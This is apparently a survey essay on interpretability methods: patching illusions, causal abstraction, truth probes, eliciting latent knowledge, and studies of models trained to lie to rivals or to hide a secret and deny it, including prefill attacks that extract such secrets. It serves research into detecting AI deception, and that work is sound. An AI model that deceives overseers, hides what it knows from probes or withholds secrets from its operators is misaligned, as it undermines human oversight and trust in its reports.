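Makelov and colleagues called these directions illusory. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that the results are simply facts about distributed representations, and that the test for illusions would also reject good explanations.

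That test removes the part of a direction that later weights ignore and checks whether the effect survives. Wu and colleagues applied it to h3 in the three-unit network, using the decomposition

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The output weights h2 by 2 and h3 by 1, so the −0.4 and the 0.8 cancel. By their calculation, patching with (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone keeps only 20% of the effect. The test would then classify even h3 as an illusion.

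But the 20% depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its length of about 0.45. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length one, and with the rescaled vector the patch gives (−1, 0.8, −0.6) and an output of +1, which is the full effect. However, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the test, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this network, although not for the reason they give. The test fails because a single output responds to only one direction. GPT-2's MLP has up to 768 such directions, so the test can be informative there.

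There is a deeper difficulty with the example. On ordinary inputs, h1 + h2 and h1 − h2 both equal x, and the output can be written as

h3 + (h1 + h2) − (h1 − h2)

On this description, the network adds x, adds it again and subtracts it. Patching along v changes one of two routes that normally cancel, so the route it reveals seems to be real. Makelov and colleagues accept that the network can be described this way, and that the MLP in GPT-2 might also contain two signals that cancel. They think such cancellation in GPT-2 is unlikely, because the same argument would put cancelling signals in every MLP between two components that communicate, whatever the MLP's weights. Wu and colleagues would welcome a well-supported case of such cancellation as evidence of hidden causal structure.

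They doubt that GPT-2 provides one. Patching along the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, while the model gets 91.6% right without intervention, so they consider the search a failure. They also object to measuring preferences instead of answers. If a model gives one name a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers it to 50.25%, the preference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the preference by half is worth noticing. GPT-2 starts with average odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. Reducing the preference by 46.7% brings the odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a real change but leaves the model fairly confident.

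In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, and that many directions could do that without revealing how the model recalls facts.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the name task, patching changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the two teams largely agree about where GPT-2 uses the signal. They disagree about what a successful patch in the MLP would mean, including whether two routes that always cancel count as part of the model's mechanism. Under the definition of causal use given at the beginning, such routes don't count, because the order of the names has no net effect through them on ordinary inputs.

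However, Wu and colleagues go too far when they infer from the 4% that the MLP's activations carry hardly any information about the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues had found that those activations distinguish the two orders.

### Activations outside the natural range

The patched vector (0, 1, −1) takes its value along v from one real run and everything else from another, but no single input produces this combination. Installing only values that the model produces by itself is therefore not a complete safeguard if a search was free to choose the direction. Copying the whole component as well is a useful check, and it exposes the problem in this example.

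Other experiments depart from natural values much more obviously. Grant and colleagues point out that some researchers multiply a feature's value by as much as fifteen. Grant's group proposed adding a penalty for unnatural activations when training an intervention, but Liu notes that the penalty reduces all departures from natural values, not just harmful ones.

One practical response is to flag suspicious patches automatically. *reward-lens* (2026) describes software for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The software records the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each component's ordinary activations, and then measures how far a patched activation a lies from them:

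D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

This distance accounts for activations varying more in some directions than in others. If D exceeds 2 and the patch produces at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs, the software labels the departure harmful. If the effect is smaller, it labels the departure harmless.

The threshold makes sense only if the software adjusts for the number of entries in the vector, because a typical activation made up of 768 independent, normally distributed numbers has a D of about 28. The labels are also only guesses about mechanism, since an unusual activation may have a large effect by the model's normal route. In Liu's experiments with planted pathways, distance from natural activations was a worse guide than chance, which is a reason not to rely on such flags alone.

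### Matching a network to an algorithm

Distributed alignment search was designed for a more ambitious purpose than finding one signal. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, wanted to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, including its intermediate steps. They relied on the theory of causal abstraction. Let τ translate states of the network, and interventions on it, into states of the algorithm and interventions on that. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input x and intervention i,

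τ(network on x after i) = algorithm on τ(x) after τ(i)

In other words, changing part of the network must have the same effect as changing the matching step of the algorithm.

In one task, the network receives four items, w, x, y and z, and must report whether the statements "w = x" and "y = z" have the same truth value. An obvious algorithm evaluates each statement and then compares the results. Suppose the items are red, red, blue and green. Then "w = x" is true and "y = z" is false, so the answer is no. In a second input, red, blue, green, green, "w = x" is false. If the algorithm uses that value but otherwise runs on the original input, both statements are false and the answer becomes yes. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should also change to yes when researchers replace the activations that hold the value of "w = x" with those from the second input. Interchange intervention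 accuracy is the percentage of such exchanges on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Single units may give a poor match even when the network does follow the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs "true" when two inputs, p and q, are both 1:

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

Two units, h1 and h2, hold the inputs p and q rotated by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. To change p from 0 to 1 in a run where q = 1, we could try copying h1 from a run in which both inputs are 1. This gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 0.94, a total of 1.54, so the output stays "false" when it should be "true". Rotating the units back gives one coordinate for p and another for q. Copying only the coordinate for p and then restoring the rotation gives a total of 1.88, so the output is correctly "true".

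Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation from examples while keeping the network's weights fixed. It rotates the activations, swaps some of the coordinates and rotates the result back. On the task with four items, it matched a small network to the algorithm with 100% accuracy. A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied to the language model Alpaca, also learns how many coordinates each step of the algorithm needs.

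Even when accuracy is 100%, it can be unclear what the matched coordinates represent. Geiger and colleagues tested a language model on whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", and found coordinates that behaved exactly like a variable for this relation. Further analysis showed that these coordinates represented the identities of the two words separately. In the network for the four-item task, by contrast, the coordinates for "w = x" could not be split into separate representations of w and x.

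### Maps that fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not restrict researchers to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may use any invertible map between activations and coordinates, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, which makes the test nearly uninformative. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, that for each output, every layer has some activation that can produce it, and that the algorithm's steps can be laid out along the network's layers.

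Like a powerful enough probe, an unrestricted map can in effect identify the inputs in an exchange. It can then compute the algorithm's answer and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer, so the map itself carries out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem does not imply that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

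Experiments show that it is often possible to learn a nonlinear map that matches an algorithm to a network. On the task with four items, a nonlinear map reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. Another test used Pythia language models on the name task, with an algorithm that checks the order of the names and then chooses one. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. They could also match it to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which had never learned the task, although less accurately than before training.

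Restricting the map to rotations gave more believable results. In the 410-million-parameter model, the map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end. But at times it exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a rotation may supply something the model lacks. Sutter and colleagues leaned towards reading this pattern as support for linear coding, but said they could not justify the inference formally.

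Rotations may miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, but more flexible maps may find algorithms that the network does not follow. Rotations seem to have missed little in language models so far. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use nonlinear codes. The absence of examples is only moderate evidence, because most searches have used linear methods.

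Testing the map on new material helps show whether it has learned a general method. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear map did badly, which suggests that it had learned particular names instead. But a misleading direction can also pass this kind of test. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects, places and sentence patterns, and patching along the misleading MLP direction still cut the model's preference by 46.7%.

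## True and false statements: what truth probes read

Researchers who train probes to tell true statements from false ones hope the probes will help with questions that people cannot check, where a model may have information that people lack. GPT-2's choice between two names, by contrast, is something anyone can check. Work on these probes grew out of the worry that a probe could pass every available test while detecting something other than truth.

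### Two reporters with the same training score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account, even though the footage shows a safe diamond.

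The obvious remedy is to add a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter has to be trained on situations people understand, because those are the only ones for which they can supply the right answers. Training might produce a *direct translator*, which turns the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. But it might also produce a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Where the human labels are correct, the two reporters give the same answers and so have the same training loss. Their answers differ when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when the owner most needs the reporter. If some of the labels are mistaken, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistakes.

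A probe trained on human labels has the same problem. Christiano and colleagues reasoned about imagined worst cases, so they showed how such training could fail but not how often it does.

### Contrast-consistent search

One response was to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". The method records the model's activations for both, and subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the final word alone no longer separates them. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for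 "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises low-confidence outputs. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 when p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 when both are 0.5.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the CCS probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on labels. (The CCS loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever gave the higher accuracy.) They also put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probes' accuracy hardly changed. Correctly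 answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy simply by being unusual, rather than by leading UnifiedQA to give answers it represented as false.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "cat", and let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has the loss

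[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

No truth probe can do better. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that a linear probe could take this form or that training would find it. For a linear probe to work this way, the activations must encode the combination of the property and the final word, as well as the property itself. The probe's output must rise with h in the "Yes" text and fall with h in the "No" text, but if the model encoded the property in the same way in both texts, the probe would give them the same probability.

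Experiments showed that CCS probes often detect something other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to the model Chinchilla, each ending in a randomly chosen word, either "Banana" or "Shed". Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the probes identified the random word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's tone. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the last word matched the word in Alice's sentence. In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half the probes then gave her answer for a new company before she had said anything about it.

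Adding more consistency rules would probably not help, because a simulated character's beliefs can also be consistent. CCS also made much the same predictions as a standard method that finds the direction of greatest variation and ignores consistency. CCS therefore seems to have worked when truth was the most prominent remaining difference between the two texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also identifies this assumption.

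### Equally accurate probes with unequal effects

None of these experiments tested whether a model uses what the probe finds. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) returned to labelled statements and added interventions. They first used patching to choose where to probe. Given "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", LLaMA-2-13B should answer "FALSE", and changing Chicago to Toronto should change the answer. Copying vectors from the Toronto run into the Chicago run affected the output at the city's name and the final token, as expected. It also had an effect around the full stop that ends the statement, where the vectors seemed to summarise whether the whole statement was true.

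The researchers trained three kinds of probe on these vectors: logistic regression (the usual method), CCS, and the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. All three were about equally accurate on a separate set of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They then added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements and subtracted it from those for true ones, scaling it so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true one. The table shows the effect on the model's answers as a fraction of the difference between true and false statements without the intervention.

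| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities, with negations | difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
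| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Marks and Tegmark explain the differences in the smaller model by what logistic regression tries to achieve. Suppose t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, another feature f is +1 or −1 independently of t, and the activations are

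h = t·(1, 0) + f·(0.6, 0.8)

The average for true statements minus the average for false ones is (2, 0), which points along the truth direction. Logistic regression looks for the boundary with the widest margin, so it reads along (0.8, −0.6), where f has no influence. Both probes classify every example correctly. But scaling the second direction in the way described above gives the shift

(1.28, −0.96) = 2·(1, 0) − 1.2·(0.6, 0.8)

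This changes "false" into "true" but also lowers f by 1.2, to −0.2 or −2.2, values that no real input produces. A classifier that ignores f is more reliable, but moving an activation along the classifier's direction changes f. The harm depends on how later layers respond to f. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of probe had much more similar effects.

The probes in the last two rows learned to separate likely from unlikely endings of text that stated no facts, and they did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. Yet one of their directions was among the more effective in the smaller model. For the Spanish words, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so even the successful shifts may have changed the plausibility the model assigned to a statement rather than its truth. Marks and Tegmark also say that they cannot separate truth from "commonly believed",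 so their evidence does not rule out a human simulator.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one possible reason why a model trained to predict text would represent whether statements are true, even though much of that text is false. True statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so tracking whether a passage has been accurate so far helps a model predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer trained on artificial text of this kind first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false along a line. If larger models have a truth direction for this reason, they may use it to judge the reliability of a passage without using it to answer questions.

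### A truth probe split into features

A direction that affects the output may be a mixture of parts that matter to the model and parts that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took apart a published truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and gave it statements on six subjects, such as cities and inventors, along with their negations. It had to reply "True" or "False". The probe reads the activations at layer 20 just before the reply, and its AUROC there was 0.98. (The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

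The analysis had four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation vector h as approximately the sum of fᵢ·dᵢ over 16,384 features, where dᵢ is a feature's direction and fᵢ is how strongly it is active.
2. If w is the probe's direction, its score w·h is roughly the sum of fᵢ(w·dᵢ). The first ranking orders the features by the size of w·dᵢ, their alignment with the probe.
3. Let M be the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The second ranking orders the features by the average size of ∂M/∂fᵢ, which measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the feature.
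4. To delete a set of features, subtract their fᵢ·dᵢ from h, let the model continue, and count how many answers flip.

The two rankings had little in common. They shared two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. Chance would give overlaps of about 0.02 and 2.4 features, so the rankings are related, but their rank correlation over all the features was just 0.10.

Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting equally large sets that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random sets flipped 1%. The probe's score, by contrast, shifted by 24% when the researchers deleted the probe-only features and by 5% when they deleted the shared ones. The model still replied with "True" or "False" every time. The share of flipped answers peaked at 31% with 96 shared features deleted and fell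 to 10% with 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

The gap between 13% and 6% arises partly because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features for their influence on the answer and left such features out of the probe-only group. The gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when they ranked the features on one half of the statements and deleted them on the other. The small overlap between the rankings is more informative, because the procedure didn't prevent the features most aligned with the probe from also being those the answer is most sensitive to.

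But neither ranking accounts for how active a feature normally is. A feature closely aligned with the probe adds nothing to its score if it is never active on these statements, while a less aligned feature can add a lot if it is very active. Tiwari and colleagues therefore made a third selection by learning a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature, to reproduce the probe's scores from as few features as possible. The table compares sets of 16 features, averaged over five runs.

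| Features deleted | Answers flipped (%) | Shift in the probe's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's actual scores | 17.6 | 39.9 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 16.4 |
| Answer most sensitive to them | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The most effective set was chosen without using any information about the model's answers. It shared only three features with the 16 most aligned ones, and deleting it flipped almost as many answers as deleting the probe's whole direction (18.1%). It also moved the probe's score the most. So in this model, the features the probe mostly responds to in practice do affect the answer, but it would be a mistake to identify them from the probe's weights alone. The paper's title suggests a wider separation between reading and use than this comparison supports, although the paper's conclusion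 is suitably narrow.

On 800 statements, deleting the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this to mean that the features supply evidence for "True", but the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times, so it had many more "True" answers to change. The deletion changed 12.1% of the "True" answers and 4.4% of the "False" answers, a much smaller imbalance than in the raw counts. It also did not make the model more honest, as accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model had been instructed to deceive, and if it had done so consistently, its original accuracy would have been close to zero. It seems instead to have leaned strongly towards "True", which makes it a rather poor example of deception.

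The results cover one model, one layer and one task, and they vary by subject. In a sample balanced across subjects, the deletion flipped 24% of answers to statements about the meanings of Spanish words and 13% of answers to negated versions. It flipped 0% and 14%, respectively, for statements about classes of animals. The researchers tried the same analysis on a probe for cheating in computer code, but the autoencoder preserved only 26% of that probe's signal, so deleting features could not test what the probe read.

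Probes like this one also read only a single token position. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the effect a probe implies for a feature with the estimated effect of deleting that feature. In 213 of the 548 cases where the estimated effect was non-negligible, the feature was never active at the final token, the only one the probe read.

### The truth or the prescribed answer

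The problem of the two reporters also arises when the researcher knows the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had models play a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and then either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell the ally the truth and give the rival the other value. For an ally, the true value and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies receives identical labels for both. For a rival they are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the truth has an AUROC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer.

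A version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reward to play this game lied to the rival every time. A probe trained on the ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in the rival conversations, because it tracked the prescribed answer almost perfectly. This does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth from probes, since a second probe, trained on conversations of both kinds, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true value was still recoverable, though it may have been only a leftover copy of the value in the prompt.

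The remedy requires labelled examples of lies, which people monitoring an undetected liar will not have. Probing earlier layers may help, since the ally-trained probes were accurate there and gave reversed answers only in later layers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* also found that middle-layer probes usually tracked the right answer in models trained to make mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared.

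Jayabahu also steered the models by adding probe directions to their activations. In the reward-trained Gemma, adding the perfect truth probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to the rival truthful. In a model that had only been told to deceive, the share of truthful answers when the value was 1 ranged from 37% to 52%, depending on steering strength. With the ally-trained probe's direction, it ranged from 16% to 93%. The worse truth probe gave much better control, perhaps because it followed the answer the model was about to give.

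The reward-trained model must use the true value, because it could not give the wrong value every time without it. The failed steering shows only that pushing along this direction, at the layers and strengths tested, does not change what the model does with the true value. The successful steering is also ambiguous, because adding the same vector every time could simply favour the answer "1".

### Deleting and steering truth directions

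Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, make a stronger claim about Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. When a question assumed a falsehood and asked about something else, the model went along with the falsehood for 18 of 25 facts. They then examined 25 cases in which the model gave the false answer although they could detect the correct one in its activations. A truth probe at layer 10 was 77% accurate, but deleting its direction restored the correct answer in none of these cases. Deleting the direction that promotes the false word, across a range of later layers, restored the correct answer in 11 cases. Deleting a random direction or the direction for an unrelated word restored it in none.

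They conclude that the probe's direction has no causal role in the answer. However, even if the model relied on that direction, deleting information about which statements are true would not be expected to correct its false answers. A better test would count how often the deletion turned correct answers into wrong ones. The deletion may also have left other copies of the information in place. The layer where a probe is most accurate is also not necessarily the right one to test. In the pretrained models that Jiang studied, deletion did the most damage several layers earlier. The 11 restored answers do show that the false word's direction matters, but this is unsurprising, since a model prevented from promoting one answer will sometimes give the next best.

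In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared narrow and general truth directions. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the others, but were close to chance at detecting lies that a model told in order to agree with a user (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the kinds could also detect these lies. The researchers then steered Llama-3.1-8B along each type of direction while it compared right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. The narrow directions raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%.

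Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend that a probe can read, made up of narrower directions that alone influence the output. The choice of test could also explain the result, because factual questions suit directions learned from facts, while the general direction also had to cover agreeing with users. The direction specific to that kind of lying did even more harm. The effects are small and the model was steered in only one setting, so the experiment is weak evidence that general truth directions have no influence. It better supports the narrower claim that a direction can apply more broadly without having more influence.

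Steering away from deception has produced larger effects, though not always in the expected direction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used a judge to score how deceptive a model's replies were. On prompts that sometimes led the model to make things up, the average score was 6.2. Subtracting a direction taken from prompts that told the model to deceive reduced the score to 1.3, while six random directions of the same strength gave scores from 4.1 to 10.5. But when the direction was taken from replies in which the model had deceived without being told to, subtracting it raised the score to 20.4, and the replies remained coherent.

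A lower rate of lying can also mean that the model has stopped doing the task properly. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) describes a system that steers only when a detector predicts deception. Without it, half of the outcomes were honest and half dishonest. The share of honest outcomes peaked at a steering strength of 2.0. Raising the strength to 2.5 reduced dishonest outcomes further but made more outcomes invalid.

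*Four Bridges* (2026) reports a clearer success in a game where one agent knows that a certain room is deadly and can warn the others or mislead them. As the researchers increased the strength of an honesty direction, deception fell from 67% of runs to none and honesty rose from 6% to 92%, with 49 runs at each strength. This is good evidence that the direction can control the behaviour, but not that the agent's choice normally depends on it. A variant of the game could test that. In six of eight models, deception also fell sharply when the uninformed agents knew that someone in the group had the information. If the agent's choice depends on the honesty direction, this change to the game should shift the activations along it, and copying that shift into the original game should make the agent more honest.

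## Secrets and withheld answers: knowledge missing from the output

Researchers can also use truth probes to compare answers to the same question. If a probe regularly scores the right answer highest when the model gives a wrong one, the model may have information missing from its output.

### Choosing among a model's own answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probes worked best on activations at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, reading the activations there instead of at the end of the reply raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. A strong baseline based on the model's output probabilities reached 0.75.

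Orgad and colleagues then had the model answer each question 30 times and let the probe choose one of the answers. Accuracy rose on all three tasks. It rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions, including those the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right. They concluded that a model can encode which answer is correct and still give a wrong one. However, a probe trained on one task was rarely more useful on another than the output probabilities were, unless the two tasks called for similar skills.

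Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea of hidden knowledge into a definition. Let S(q, a) be any score for answer a to question q that someone can compute from the model. The model's knowledge of the answer, relative to that score, is

K = share of (correct, incorrect) pairs of answers with S(q, correct) > S(q, incorrect)

A score is external if it uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, and internal if it also uses activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

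One example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers. Two are correct and four are incorrect, so there are eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to compare.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it true | Probe |
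|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but it gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct. A K of 1 therefore means that the ranking is right and does not imply high confidence anywhere in the model.

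Gekhman and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. In all twelve combinations of model and question type, the probe gave a higher average K than any external score. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%.

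The models' usual answers to these questions were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy to 23.7%, or to 32.0% when the correct answer was always included in the list. Even then, the probe scored a wrong answer highest for about two-thirds of the questions.

### Whether the probe supplies part of the answer

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned the tested facts from its labels, but it could have learned cues that tend to go with correct answers. In the Volvo example, ranking answers higher if they share a word with the question would also get all eight pairs right. The probe had also learned from about 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores had no such training. Training the same kind of probe on a model that has never encountered the facts could measure how much cues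 contribute. If that probe ranked the answers nearly as well, the first probe's success would be little evidence of what the first model knows.

Another difficulty is that the probe reads activations from after the model has been given an answer and processed it. A model answering by itself may never reach that state. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a name on the tip of one's tongue. People in that position often recognise the name as soon as they hear it. In O'Brien and Opie's terms, the fact may be only potentially explicit while the model is answering. Part of the gap does seem to be between recognising an answer and producing it, since asking the models whether each answer was true always ranked the answers better than the probability of generating them did.

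A ranking also does not show that the model uses the information the probe extracts. Gekhman and colleagues did not intervene on the activations. A researcher could shift the activations along the probe's direction while the model evaluates a proposed answer, and check whether the evaluation changes. Another test is to ask questions whose answers depend on the fact. If a model never names a book's author but correctly gives that author's birthplace, the author's identity is probably affecting its output.

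### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied hidden information with known effects by training models to act on a secret and deny having it (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*).

| Design | Model | Secret | How the secret affects behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Gemma 2 9B | a word, such as "gold" | the model gives hints about the word |
| Side constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | the model follows the instruction |
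| User gender | Gemma 2 9B | whether the user is male or female | the model's advice suits that gender |

Only the second design includes the secret in the prompt, encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as text. The other models had to infer their secrets from training examples that never stated them.

Cywiński and colleagues checked that each secret influenced behaviour. When they asked the Taboo model to give a hint for any word, it tended to choose the secret one. The gender model did well on questions that could not be answered reliably without knowing the user's gender. All the trained models did far better on such tests than the original models, and about as well as the original models did when the prompt stated the secret.

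A smaller language model, the auditor, then guessed the secret from one conversation and the output of an extraction method. Some methods read the secret-keeping model's activations. The logit lens, for example, applies the model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer, which gives a list of words the model might be about to produce. Other methods work only through the input. In a prefill attack, the researcher writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In a variant, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy may not apply.

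In ordinary conversations, where the model was acting on its secret, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders usually helped the auditor. Applying the same methods to the original models did not help, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which the original Llama could already partly decode. Without this control, the auditor's correct guesses might have come from words that any model would have represented in that conversation.

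When the researchers asked for the secret directly, the two prefill methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for gender and the encoded instructions. Reading activations helped less, and almost nothing worked on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret. A secret that shapes the model's hints may therefore be absent from its activations during a refusal, so failing to find it there does not show that the model never uses it.

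An earlier draft reported much better results for reading the activations of the Taboo models. Narrow training on one word had left traces of that word throughout the activations, even where it was irrelevant to the conversation. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat removed most of this artificial advantage. The earlier experiments did decode a secret that the models used, but the decoded traces were probably not what the models relied on to give hints.

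Prefilling has an advantage over a probe as evidence because it doesn't need a classifier trained by researchers. When the model completes "My secret is:" correctly, its own layers have turned the stored information into words, so the information was in a form the model could use. A correct completion doesn't show which activations carry the information in an ordinary conversation.

### Activations put into words

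Some methods use a second language model, called a verbaliser, to describe activations in sentences. Patchscopes copies the vector for one token into a new run of a model with a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and treats the continuation as a description of the vector. This needs no training if the verbaliser is a copy of the model under study. LatentQA trains the copy to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers.

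Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended LatentQA with about a million varied examples. Their oracles learned to answer questions about a model's instructions, to classify texts, and to predict the words before or after the point where the activations came from. To show an oracle a vector v, they add it to the oracle's own vector h at a placeholder token, after rescaling it to the same length:

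h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

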